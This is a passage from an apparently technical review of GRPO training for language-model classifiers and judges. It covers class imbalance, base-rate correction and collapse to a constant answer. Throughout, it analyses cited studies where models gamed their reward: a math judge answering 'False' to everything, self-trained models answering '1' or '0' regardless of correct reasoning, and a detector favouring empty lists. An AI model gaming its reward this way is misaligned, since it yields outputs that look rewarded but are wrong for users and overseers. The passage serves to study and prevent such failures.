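With equal shares of "yes" and "no" prompts, the policy therefore moves back toward "no", because it is already nearly always right on the "yes" prompts and has much more to gain on the "no" prompts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation leaves both signs unchanged. *CoVerRL* (2026) derives a similar effect for models that judge answers. When a judge recognizes correct answers reliably but wrong ones inconsistently, GRPO gives the wrong ones more weight until the judge recognizes both about equally well.

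This restoring force requires a policy that distinguishes the classes at least a little and still varies its answers. If t = f, the two terms cancel at equal shares. At "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the pull toward "no" is only about 0.005, fifteen times weaker than in the example, and most groups contain only identical answers. Balancing the prompts from the start is therefore much more promising than balancing them after the policy has collapsed.

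### The wrong base rate

A model trained on equal shares of positive and negative cases learns to start from a 50% chance of each answer. If only 5% of cases are positive when people use the model, this starting point leads to many false alarms.

A detector that flags 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones will flag 450 positives and 50 negatives among 1,000 cases split equally, so its precision is 90%. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases are positive, it flags 45 positives and 95 negatives, and its precision falls to 45 ÷ 140, or about 32%. Its accuracy is still 90%, but always answering "no" would now be 95% accurate.

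For a model that outputs probabilities, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. If π is the share of positives in use, then

odds in use = odds after balanced training × π/(1 − π)

If the training split is not 50/50, the result must also be divided by the odds of a positive in training. A balanced model that gives a case a 90% chance of being positive has odds of 9 to 1. With π = 0.05, the correction multiplies these odds by 1/19, giving 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. On the log-odds scale, it subtracts 2.94 from every prediction. The correction assumes that balancing changed only how common each class is, not what its members look like. Adding new minority prompts can violate this assumption. A correction of this kind works after undersampling, but Liu found that it fails after SMOTE, which creates synthetic minority examples by interpolating between real ones.

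van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the distortion in logistic regression models that estimate the risk of ovarian cancer. About 19% of the patients in the training data had a malignant tumor. Balancing by three different methods inflated the predicted log-odds by 1.32 to 1.50 on average, while the formula predicts 1.44. The models ranked patients no better than before. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, obtained a similar result on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, where balancing worsened the probabilities and did not improve the ranking.

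The size of the distortion depends on the model, however. In Liu's tree-based classifiers, weighting the classes raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that imbalance is not a problem in itself. In their case study, the unbalanced model detected about 30% of the malignant tumors at the usual threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumors in the training data, had much the same effect as balancing. This is a good argument against balancing the training data when a model outputs a usable probability for every case. It doesn't apply to a policy that has collapsed into a constant answer. If the policy answers "no" with the same near-certainty on every prompt, no threshold can separate the prompts where "yes" is correct from the rest.

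The lower precision may also be acceptable. When 5% of cases are positive, a rule that treats both answers as equally likely is optimal if missing a positive is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Balancing the data amounts to choosing that ratio, even if the developers didn't intend to.

### Correcting the base rate after training

Developers can balance the prompts during training and adjust the threshold afterward. Adjusting the threshold works less well for models that reason before answering. The reasoning usually states the conclusion before the final word, so that word's probability reflects how firmly the model settled on an answer and is a poor measure of how uncertain the case was.

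*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested a fine-tuned safety classifier at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts. The classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

The same difficulty arises after reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta with GRPO to detect policy violations and chose the threshold on separate validation data. The probabilities of the final verdict clustered near 0 and 1. Averaging them over several sampled chains of reasoning raised recall by 0.03 to 0.05 at 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the flags were correct. Having the model give a first verdict, answer several narrower questions and then give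 a final verdict also helped, raising recall at the same precision from 0.05 to 0.59 on one task. These results show that thresholds can work after reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues did not use a threshold to undo the effect of balanced training.

A right-or-wrong reward favors always giving the more probable answer. The longer training with this reward continues, the less the share of "yes" among many rollouts can stand in for a probability in the odds correction.

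One alternative is to reward the model for stating an accurate probability. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Standard GRPO made the model overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.29. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced the error to 0.04 and left accuracy about the same. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms did equally well. This suggests the odds correction could work after reinforcement learning, although Bereket and Leskovec used a balanced dataset and did not test the model at a different base rate.

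Recalibration, which fits a simple curve from the model's scores to observed frequencies on held-out data, can replace the formula. It reduced the average calibration error of Liu's SMOTE-trained classifiers from 0.061 to 0.021. But Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which balanced models remained miscalibrated after standard recalibration. These tests all used ordinary classifiers, so they provide little evidence about how well recalibration would work on a policy whose scores cluster at the extremes.

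Developers could also restore the natural shares late in training, once the policy has learned to tell the classes apart. This seems untested in reinforcement learning. For the detector above, further training on accuracy at those shares would lead the policy back to always saying "no", because its positive impressions have a likelihood ratio of only 9, while negatives outnumber positives 19 to 1. Restoring the natural shares makes sense only if some prompts contain evidence with a likelihood ratio above 19, or if the reward penalizes missed positives more heavily.

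### Balanced overall, lopsided within groups

A dataset with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers can still be unbalanced within parts of it. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are short and half are long, and the correct answer is "yes" for 400 of the short ones and 100 of the long ones. Each answer is correct for 500 prompts, so a constant answer scores only 50%. But a policy that says "yes" to every short prompt and "no" to every long one scores 80% using only prompt length. Its balanced accuracy is also 80%, so that measure doesn't expose the shortcut either.

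Attempts to balance a dataset can create such a pattern. For example, developers might add a negated copy of every question, pairing "Is 91 prime?" with "Is 91 not prime?", so that exactly half of the answers are "yes" and half are "no". But if 75% of the original answers were "no", then 75% of the answers to the negated copies are "yes". A policy that answers "yes" whenever the question contains "not", and "no" otherwise, is then right 75% of the time.

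A model can also use the source of its data as a shortcut. *When More is Less* (2023) studies medical models trained on data from two hospitals, one of which has a higher rate of a disease. The models can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Equalizing the share of sick patients between the hospitals often improved performance on the group where the model did worst, but not always, partly because balancing discarded data. Balancing helped more consistently in comparisons that held the amount of data fixed.

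In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) show how to balance within groups and still use the information that balancing removes. They used ordinary classifier training, not reinforcement learning, to detect when a model describing an image mentions an object that is not there. Always answering "correct" would have been right for more than 84% of the mentions. Invented objects also tended to appear late in the description and to be mentioned only once, so a classifier could do well using only position and repetition.

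They therefore repeated examples of the rarer class until both classes were equally common for any given position and number of repetitions. Position and repetition then no longer predicted the answer on their own, and the classifier had to rely on other evidence, namely signals recorded inside the model as it wrote the description. A second classifier, trained on the original shares, estimated the probability that a mention is correct from position and repetition alone. If f is the first estimate and g the second, the combined probability is

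f·g ÷ (f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

This is the odds correction from above, with a separate base rate for each kind of mention. Suppose the balanced classifier gives a mention a 70% chance of being correct. If 90% of mentions with that position and repetition count are correct, the combined probability is 95%. If only 60% are correct, the combined probability is 78%.

Zohrabi and colleagues used the result to remove invented objects from descriptions. An error score for whole descriptions averaged 19.4 with the full method and 25.8 with a single classifier trained on the unbalanced data. The single-classifier version lacks both the balancing and the separate base rates, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

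The second classifier matters because a shortcut can also be real evidence. If long mathematical solutions contain more errors, their length is a legitimate reason for suspicion. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves misleading correlations and too much discards meaningful information. The size of the dataset also limits how many features can be balanced at once. Ten topics, three length ranges and four sources make 120 combinations, so 250 "True" prompts would provide only about two for each.

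When prompts ask for several answers, the training data needs to be balanced over whole answer patterns, not just over each item. Suppose a prompt has five yes-or-no items, each evenly split between "yes" and "no" across the data, and the reward is 1 if all five answers are right and 0 otherwise. Answering "yes" to all five then earns 0.03 on average if all 32 possible patterns are equally common, but 0.50 if the five correct answers always agree.

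Averaging the weights of the individual answers does not achieve this. Park and colleagues average them for photographs that show several pests, where the reward gives partial credit. If one pest has a weight of 5 and four others have a weight of 1, the photograph gets a weight of 1.8, so most of the correction for the rare pest disappears. Weighting by the whole pattern avoids this dilution but can require extreme weights. A pattern found in 0.1% of the prompts would need a weight of about 31 to count as much as each of the 31 others. Weighting can't help with a pattern that never occurs, so developers would have to write prompts for it.

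## Controlled comparisons with known labels

The calculations so far imply that a policy should drift toward a constant answer when the majority class's share of the prompts exceeds the policy's accuracy, and that equal label shares should prevent the drift. The cleanest test is to train the same model on the same task twice and change only the label shares, and two research groups have done roughly this. Two others found a constant answer, or a strong lean toward one, that unequal labels could not fully explain, and they reduced it by changing how GRPO weights its updates. In all four studies the correct answers came from people, records or a checking program, not from the model itself.

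### A judge trained on 75% wrong solutions

The mathematics judge that ended up answering "False" to everything is part of Mirror-Critique, a system that Yang and colleagues published in September 2025. To get training data for the judge, they trained a second model, the solver, with GRPO on mathematics problems and saved the solutions it wrote during training. A program determined the correct verdict on each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. A small language model that could see the reference solution then wrote critiques ending in "True" or "False", and the team kept those with the correct verdict. They first fine-tuned the judge on these critiques, because the base model hardly ever produced a usable one. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using 16 rollouts per solution and rewarding correct verdicts.

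In the run that failed, about 75% of the solutions were wrong. The judge quickly shifted its predictions toward "False" and tended to give that verdict for every solution. The team then sampled correct and incorrect solutions 1:1, and the problem disappeared. The evidence is one chart of training statistics, captioned "Reward Hacking on Imbalanced Data", and a five-sentence paragraph.

The short paragraph reporting this result, which bears directly on the question, omits the number of runs, the model size (the team trained judges with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and the final share of "False" verdicts. The most important omission is the judge's accuracy when reinforcement learning began. A small model fresh from fine-tuning could easily score below the 75% that a constant answer gets, so the collapse is unsurprising, but readers can't check the calculation against this run without the starting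 accuracy.

Accuracy gains over a plain majority vote are better evidence that the judge trained on balanced data learned to tell solutions apart. A judge that always answered "False" would give the same result as the plain vote, so any improvement must come from verdicts that vary. With 16 solutions per problem, the smaller judge raised accuracy over five benchmarks from the plain vote's 55.7% to 58.2%. Before reinforcement learning, the same judge reached only 55.5%. For the larger judge, accuracy was 61.8% with the plain vote, 62.2% before reinforcement learning and 63.0% after. Yang and colleagues don't report these figures for the judge trained on unbalanced data.

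The final recipe also had a second filter, which kept only question–solution pairs with an accuracy below 60% so that the judge would focus more on correct solutions that are in the minority. If "accuracy" here means how often the solver got the question right, the filter removes easy questions, which weakens a shortcut that 1:1 sampling does not remove. A judge could get a good reward by estimating how hard the question is, without reading the solution, because most solutions to easy questions are right and most solutions to hard ones are wrong. Yang and colleagues credit the 1:1 sampling alone with ending the collapse, and they do not say whether the failed run also used the filter.

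### Readmissions, contracts and conference papers

Zhou and colleagues made a fuller comparison in 2026 with EXTC, a text classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a label. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on three tasks:

- ContractNLI, where the model decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The rarest of the three labels makes up 11% of the data.
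- ICLR reviews, where the model reads the reviews of a machine-learning paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. The rarer outcome makes up 37%.
- Hospital readmission, predicted from discharge summaries. 22% of the patients returned.

Their version of GRPO, BD-GRPO (balanced dynamic GRPO), is the method described earlier that balances the classes and then discards uniform groups. For readmission, each update uses 16 patients, eight from each class. The algorithm draws 48 candidates per class, samples eight rollouts for each candidate, and keeps the first eight candidates per class with mixed groups, in which some rollouts are right and some wrong. When reinforcement learning began, 28.5% of the training patients had mixed groups, so 48 candidates would yield about 14 usable ones per class if both classes had that rate.

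Without class quotas, the same procedure would draw 96 candidates at the natural shares, and about 21 of them would be readmitted patients. If mixed groups were equally common in both classes, the 16 patients kept for the batch would include three or four readmissions and twelve or thirteen non-readmissions.

The table gives the macro-F1 of the model before reinforcement learning and after three variants of it.

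| Training | ContractNLI | ICLR reviews | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| Discarding uniform groups, no balancing | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| Balancing, no discarding | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |
| Both | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |

On readmission, reinforcement learning without balancing made the model worse, and it then predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. This run and the full method used the same starting model, learning rate, number of steps and rollouts per patient, and differed only in the class quotas. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on balanced classes, but that did not prevent the decline once reinforcement learning returned to the natural class shares.

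The collapse may have gone further than 6%. For every run, Zhou and colleagues report the saved version with the best macro-F1 on validation data, so the 0.586 comes from the unbalanced run's best saved version.

Another of their measures, which scores how well a patient's record supports each sentence of the model's reasoning, would not have revealed the nearly constant answers. The nearly constant model scored 0.080, higher than the 0.057 of the model trained with the full method. Their explanation is that the nearly constant model mostly predicted "not readmitted", and reasons for that prediction are easier to support from the record.

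Balancing made practically no difference on the other two tasks. Without it, the score was slightly higher on ContractNLI (0.857 against 0.851) and slightly lower on ICLR reviews (0.823 against 0.825). Each figure comes from a single training run, and the ICLR test set has only 655 papers, so differences this small are not meaningful. The gap on readmission was much larger, at 0.066. The full method's gain over the starting model on that task was smaller, at 0.032, but was probably not due to chance (p = 0.024) according to a bootstrap test, which recomputes the scores on resampled test patients. This test accounts for chance in which patients are in the test set, but not for variation between training runs.

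Label shares alone do not explain which task collapsed, because ContractNLI has the rarest class of all and did fine. The rule from the earlier calculation does better. It compares the share of the largest class with the policy's accuracy on the training prompts, which can be estimated from the counts of uniform groups. Before reinforcement learning, all eight rollouts were right on 57.0% of the readmission patients, and the groups were mixed on another 28.5%. If the rollouts in mixed groups are right half the time, the accuracy is about 71%. The same estimate for all three tasks gives:

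| Task | Share of the largest class | Estimated accuracy before RL | Collapse without balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 78% at most | 85% | No |
| ICLR reviews | 63% | 80% | No |
| Readmission | 78% | 71% | Nearly |

Readmission is the only task where always giving the most common answer would have earned more than the starting model did. This gives the calculation some support, but there are only three tasks and the estimate is rough. The accuracy on readmission could be anywhere from 61% to 82%, depending on how many rollouts in the mixed groups were right. All the ContractNLI runs also included a small entropy bonus, which the other two tasks did not have. The bonus may have helped keep answers varied on ContractNLI, but it cannot explain why ICLR reviews were fine without balancing.

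### Balanced batches with an unbalanced signal

Equal class quotas were enough to prevent the collapse on readmission, where balancing without discarding (third row of the first table) reached 0.645, close to the full method. But the full method reached its peak three to five times faster on the three tasks, and Zhou and colleagues found that the model without discarding alternated between predicting one class too often and predicting the other too often.

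The reason is that equal numbers of prompts from each class can produce very unequal numbers of mixed groups. Suppose the policy currently leans toward "not readmitted". For most patients who did not return, all eight rollouts are right, and perhaps one group in eight is mixed. For patients who did return, perhaps four groups in eight are mixed. A batch with eight patients from each class then contains one group that pushes toward "not readmitted" and four that push toward "readmitted". In moderation, this is the restoring force from the earlier calculation, and it helps. But with only 16 patients per update, the numbers vary a lot from batch to batch, and the policy easily overshoots. It then leans toward "readmitted", patients who did not return supply most of the mixed groups, and the push reverses.

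Filling each class's quota with mixed groups gives the two classes equal numbers of mixed groups at every step, as long as there are enough. If just 10% of the candidates in a class had mixed groups, 48 candidates would yield about five, and the algorithm would fill the remaining three places with random patients from that class, most of whom would contribute nothing.

This part of the comparison is less well controlled than the first. The run without discarding took 780 steps instead of 260, to make up for its weaker signal, and it used a tighter cap on how far one update could raise a token's probability. The study lacks a fourth run with neither balancing nor discarding, which would be ordinary GRPO. Discarding uniform groups might have sped up the collapse on readmission, because it fills every update with mixed groups, and with labels in their natural proportions, the correct answer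 for most of these is "not readmitted". Under ordinary GRPO, the model might have collapsed more slowly, or not within 260 steps.

### An empty list as the safe answer

A policy can lean toward one answer even when the classes are equal. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to find hallucinations, meaning passages in a generated text that its source does not support. The model reasons about the source and the text, then lists the unsupported passages, or gives an empty list if it finds none. The data came from RAGTruth, a benchmark for which people marked the hallucinated passages in summaries, answers to questions, and articles written from structured data. About 45% of the 12,259 training texts contained a hallucination, and the team weighted these texts more heavily so that both classes counted equally.

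The reward differs between the two classes. For a text without hallucinations, an empty list gets 1 and any other list gets 0. For a text with hallucinations, an empty list gets 0 and a list of passages gets its *span-F1*, which is the F1 score computed over characters. Precision is the share of flagged characters that belong to a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated characters that the model flagged. If a text contains a hallucination but the model flags the wrong sentence, the reward is still 0.

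An invented example shows how this favors the empty list. In each group of eight rollouts, four give an empty list. On a clean text, those four earn 1 and the others earn 0, so the empty lists get an advantage of +1. On a hallucinated text, the empty lists earn 0, and the other four rollouts earn 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0 because locating the passage is hard. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the empty lists get an advantage of −0.5. Even with equal numbers of clean and hallucinated texts, an empty list therefore gets an average advantage of +0.25, and the policy learns to give more of them.

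Su and colleagues found this tilt in the untrained model's rollouts. On all three kinds of text, empty lists got higher advantages on average than lists containing passages. This held even for the articles written from structured data, where an empty list was usually wrong because 69% of the training texts contained a hallucination.

Giving a smaller reward for the empty list on clean texts doesn't help, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any weight on the reward. The team's method, class-aware policy optimization, instead multiplies every advantage on a clean text by 0.5, a value they chose on validation data. In the example, the empty list then gets an advantage of +0.5 on clean texts and −0.5 on hallucinated ones, so training no longer favors it.

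They also tried leaving out the division and shrinking the reward for a correct empty list. The next table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model alongside the advantages from the invented example. Precision, recall and F1 are averages over the three kinds of text.

| Variant | Empty list, clean text (example) | Empty list, hallucinated text (example) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
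| Standard GRPO | +1.0 | −0.5 | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| Clean-text advantages halved | +0.5 | −0.5 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| No division | +0.5 | −0.1 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| No division, clean-text reward 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.1 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| No division, clean-text reward 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

Halving the clean-text advantages raised recall by 3.9 points and lowered precision by 2.0 points. Nearly all the other differences are also in the direction expected from the example, with lower recall when the clean texts outweigh the hallucinated ones by more.

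The results fit the team's own explanation less well. Su and colleagues attribute the tilt toward empty lists to dividing by the standard deviation, but when they removed only that step, recall fell from 47.3 to 45.8. The example suggests why. Rewards on hallucinated texts are small and close together, so dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges them. Without the division, clean texts outweigh hallucinated ones 5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The tilt comes from the reward, which makes clean texts much easier to get fully right than hallucinated ones. The division blocks the simplest correction. The team also concludes that rescaling the reward cannot solve the problem. Rescaling did not give the best F1, but recall rose from 45.8 to 49.4 to 52.3 as they lowered the reward for clean texts.

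"Reward hacking", the team's term, is also rather strong for what happened. Recall drifted downward during standard GRPO training, but the finished model still found 47% of the hallucinated characters, compared with 12% before training. It leaned toward returning an empty list but was far from giving a constant answer. Most of the fix's benefit came on articles based on structured data, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. F1 fell from 51.2 to 50.9 on summaries and rose from 55.0 to 56.4 on answers to questions, where the reported standard deviations are 2.4 and 4.4. The team did not train its 14-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO, so the results do not show whether halving the advantages helps at that size.

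RAGTruth is also imbalanced across tasks. Hallucinations occur in 69% of the articles but in only about 31% of the summaries and 32% of the answers. A policy that flags every article and nothing else would be right about whether a hallucination is present 69% of the time. Weighting the two classes equally over the whole dataset would barely change that figure. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) addresses imbalance among domains, such as a training set that is mostly mathematics. It gives more weight to prompts from rare domains and to prompts on which the model's own answers disagree. This helps when small domains have too little influence on GRPO training, but it has no direct effect on constant answers, because each domain can still have a majority class.

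### A default prediction of 50%

The last of the four studies had no classes to balance, because the answer was a number. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict how people choose between two gambles. In one problem, people could take $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% took the gamble. The model reasoned about each problem and then predicted the percentage of people who chose each option. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between the predicted and actual shares, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The team trained it on 13,102 problems from choices13k, a large collection of such experiments.

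With standard GRPO, the model collapsed to writing the same chain of reasoning for every problem. It calculated the average payoff of both options, then predicted 50% for each. The calculation no longer influenced the prediction.

The team replaced the absolute error in the reward with the squared error, then with a reward based on cross-entropy, and added bonuses for varied predictions, but the model kept collapsing. Removing the division by the standard deviation finally stopped the collapse.

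Two invented problems show the effect of the division. In the first, 50% of people choose the gamble. Half of the rollouts predict 50% and get a reward of 1.00, and the other half predict 52% and get 0.98. In the second, 80% of people choose the gamble. Half of the rollouts predict 50% and get a reward of 0.70, and the other half predict 80% and get 1.00.

| | Difference in reward | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
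|---|---|---|---|
| People split 50/50 | 0.02 | +1 and −1 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| People split 80/20 | 0.30 | +1 and −1 | +0.15 and −0.15 |

The division makes moving from 52% to 50% on the first problem count as much as moving from 50% to 80% on the second, which would otherwise count 15 times as much. Zhu and colleagues give the same reason in general terms, saying that problems on which the rollouts earn nearly equal rewards get too much influence.

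The data probably contributed. An even split is the most common outcome in choices13k, so on many problems the tiny corrections all point toward 50%. But the data cannot be the whole cause, because the same model learned the task from the same problems once the division was removed. Its mean squared error on new problems fell from 0.069 before training to 0.015, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning. Removing some of the even splits from the data might also have worked, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

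In a control experiment, the team replaced the human choices with random numbers between 0 and 100% and trained without the division. The model still ended up predicting 50% for everything, and its reasoning often turned into gibberish in several languages. With random labels, 50% is the best prediction. It misses by 25 points on average, for an expected reward of 0.75, and every other fixed prediction does worse. Training with the same settings succeeded when the team generated labels from a rule that the model could work out from the problem, such as a preference for the gamble with fewer possible outcomes. Removing the division can therefore help a model stop giving a constant answer, but only if the prompts contain information that predicts the labels.

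The evidence for the collapse itself is thin. The team describes the failed runs in two paragraphs of an appendix and doesn't give training curves, scores or the number of attempts. It is also unclear how thoroughly the team tuned the repairs that failed. A larger diversity bonus, for example, might have worked.

### Varying the label shares

No single cause explains the results of all four studies. Mirror-Critique's judge collapsed without the division by the standard deviation, so the division is not necessary for a collapse. Removing it fixed the choices13k model but slightly worsened the hallucination detector's lean toward the empty list. Equal classes prevented the collapse on readmission but did not stop the detector's lean. A team that finds its model giving one answer should therefore check at least the label shares, how hard each class is to get fully right under the reward, and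 how the algorithm scales its advantages.

These studies give little evidence of how often the collapse happens. Zhou and colleagues used one seed per run, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues say how many times they saw it. Su and colleagues report standard deviations, but they also report them for commercial models they didn't train, so these figures may reflect repeated sampling from one finished model rather than repeated training runs. All the failures occurred in Qwen models with at most 7 billion parameters. A larger model would usually start with higher accuracy on the same task, and the calculation then predicts a weaker pull toward the majority class. It predicts the same pull if the larger model is given a task that is as hard for it as the original task was for the smaller model.

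The biggest gap is that none of the studies varied the label shares in steps. Mirror-Critique and EXTC each compare one unbalanced mix with one balanced mix, and the other two studies did not compare mixes. Two points cannot show whether the harm grows steadily with the imbalance or sets in suddenly. For a policy that is right about 71% of the time, as on readmission, the calculation predicts little damage from a majority class of 60% and a collapse at 80%. If the harm instead grew steadily from 50% upward, the slope toward the shared shift would matter more than the comparison of final rewards, and teams would have reason to balance even mildly uneven data.

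The readmission data would be enough to test this. About 1,760 of the 8,000 training patients returned to hospital, so every mix from 50/50 to 90/10 could use the same total of 3,520 patients. A full training run took Zhou and colleagues 3.9 hours on four H100 processors. At that rate, five mixes with three seeds each would take about 58 hours. Repeating the series from a weaker and a stronger starting model would test whether the tipping point also depends on the policy's initial accuracy, as predicted.

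## Experiments that reward agreement with the model's own majority

Reinforcement learning can also run on questions without known answers. The policy writes several rollouts for a question, a program finds the most common final answer among them, and every rollout with that answer gets a reward of 1. This *majority-vote reward* works for a while, because the most common of several answers is right more often than a single answer. But it rewards a constant answer far more than correct labels do, because a policy that always gives the same answer, whatever it is, gets the maximum reward on every prompt.

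### The vote in a group of eight

Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics question is 8. The table shows GRPO's advantages for three possible groups of rollouts.

| Answers in the group | Average reward from the vote | Advantages with the vote | Advantages with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five say 8, three say 10 | 0.625 | 8: +0.77, 10: −1.29 | 8: +0.77, 10: −1.29 |
| Three say 8, five say 10 | 0.625 | 8: −1.29, 10: +0.77 | 8: +1.29, 10: −0.77 |
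| All eight say 1 | 1 | All zero | All zero |

Majority voting gives the same update as a correct label when the majority is right. If the majority is wrong and only two answers compete, the update has the same size but points in the opposite direction. If all eight rollouts give the answer 1, the policy receives the highest possible reward and does not change. It would receive the same reward for answering 1 to every other question.

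A policy would also earn 1.0 if it solved every question, or if it gave each question its own wrong answer and repeated that answer in all eight rollouts. Giving a constant answer is therefore one of many policies that earn the maximum reward, and the reward alone does not explain why training would lead to it.

A wrong majority vote produces fewer wrong rewards when the answers are scattered. Suppose the correct answer is 8, and of eight rollouts, three give 10, two give 6, and the others give 8, 4 and 12. The vote wrongly rewards the three 10s and gives the 8 nothing, but the other four rollouts are wrong and also get nothing, as they should. Half of the rewards are correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the *reward accuracy*. It falls as the policy becomes more consistent in its wrong answer, and if all eight rollouts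 give 10, all eight rewards are wrong.

### From early gains to a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it separately on 17,398 problems from DAPO, 12,000 from MATH and 919 from past contests of the AIME, a US high-school competition. Each training step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts each. Their algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation, so that division cannot have caused the results.

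At its peak, the model roughly doubled its starting accuracy on held-out contest problems, whichever collection it trained on. With MATH and AIME it matched a model trained on correct answers, and with DAPO it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with correct answers continued to improve. When accuracy collapsed, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting version. After 1,200 steps it answered 1 to every problem, usually next to unrelated words or symbols. One full response was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Accuracy on MATH also collapsed once training went beyond two passes through the data.

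Ye and colleagues counted the answers in a similar run, in which they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 7,500 MATH problems. Over the last 50 steps, the model answered 1 in nearly every rollout. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, which includes a point for using the required answer format. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The correct answer is 1 for about 2.4% of the problems, so a model that always answered 1 would have the same accuracy.

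A model can keep reasoning correctly after its final answers have collapsed to a constant. Rahman and colleagues trained several models with a majority-vote reward on 1,024 questions each. On science questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved at first and collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that the solution in a chemistry problem needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a physics problem about a wheel with friction, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other rollouts had also ended in 0.

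It is unclear why one model's text turned into gibberish while the other's stayed coherent. Both teams set the drift penalty's coefficient to 0.001, but they applied the penalty differently.

### How agreement on one question spreads to all of them

Ye and colleagues explain the collapse by the fact that the same parameters produce the answers to all questions. They write the score of answer k on question x as

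score = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Here h(x) is the model's internal state at the point where it writes the answer, and w_k determines how strongly that state favors answer k. The last term, b_k, is the same for every question. It works like the shared shift from the earlier calculation, with one adjustable number for each possible answer. The argument then has four steps:

1. An update changes b_k in proportion to the summed advantages of the rollouts that answered k. In the second group of the table, the score for 10 gains 5 × 0.77 ÷ 8 = 0.48 and the score for 8 loses 0.48. The winner of the vote gains whether or not it is right.
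2. A higher b_k makes answer k more likely on every question, so it wins more votes elsewhere, and each of these raises b_k further.
3. Once every rollout gives the same answer, all advantages are zero and training stops. Shortly before that point, a stray different answer is always in the minority, so the next update makes it less likely.
4. The drift penalty adds up over all the tokens in a response. Changing a one-token answer costs much less than changing hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and it is enough to win the vote.

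The proof treats each answer as a single unit, even if the model writes it in several tokens. It assumes an odd group size or a fixed rule for ties, some remaining variety in the answers, and a drift penalty too weak to outweigh the reward. Step 2 also assumes that the scores of all other answers don't change.

The proof by Ye and colleagues shows that a constant answer is stable and describes a path to it, but other stable outcomes remain possible, so it does not establish their conclusion that training "inevitably" ends in one shared answer. Step 3 applies equally to a policy that gives each training question its own fixed answer, because those groups are also unanimous and stray answers are also in the minority. Step 2 starts from an answer that has already gained more than it lost over a whole batch. In a batch of 128 mathematics problems, however, votes go to many different answers,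 and an answer that wins on one problem may lose on several others.

The measurements support the fourth step more directly. During majority-vote training, the probabilities of the answer tokens quickly moved away from the starting model's, while those of the reasoning tokens moved much more slowly. This also fits the behavior of the science model that derived 68.4 grams but answered 0.

To prevent the collapse, Ye and colleagues block the update on the answer tokens, so that only the reasoning and formatting change. They still calculate the reward from the final answers. Their full method also gives partial credit to less common answers and collects extra votes by having the model compare pairs of its own solutions. Training with the full method stayed stable for ten passes through the data, but the collapse returned when they removed only the block. Training also stayed stable when they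 applied a quarter of the update to the answer tokens, but it declined gradually at half and collapsed rapidly at three quarters.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.2% across nine benchmarks with the full method and 35.6% after training on correct answers. With majority-vote training, the best version saved before the collapse averaged 32.6%.

A constant answer still earns the full reward under this method. Ye and colleagues argue that the policy could now produce one only by changing its reasoning, and that the drift this requires grows with the length of the reasoning. Their argument assumes that a fixed share of the reasoning would have to change. However, adding a short sentence such as "so the answer is 1" just before the final answer might be enough, and the block does not cover that sentence. This did not happen in their runs, but it might with longer training or a weaker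 drift penalty.

They also tested the block on open-ended writing tasks, where there is no set of possible answers to vote on. For these tasks, the reward increased with the model's certainty about the tokens in its answer. Without the block, the model soon answered nearly every task with three dots, while with the block it continued to write real texts.

### When the collapse comes

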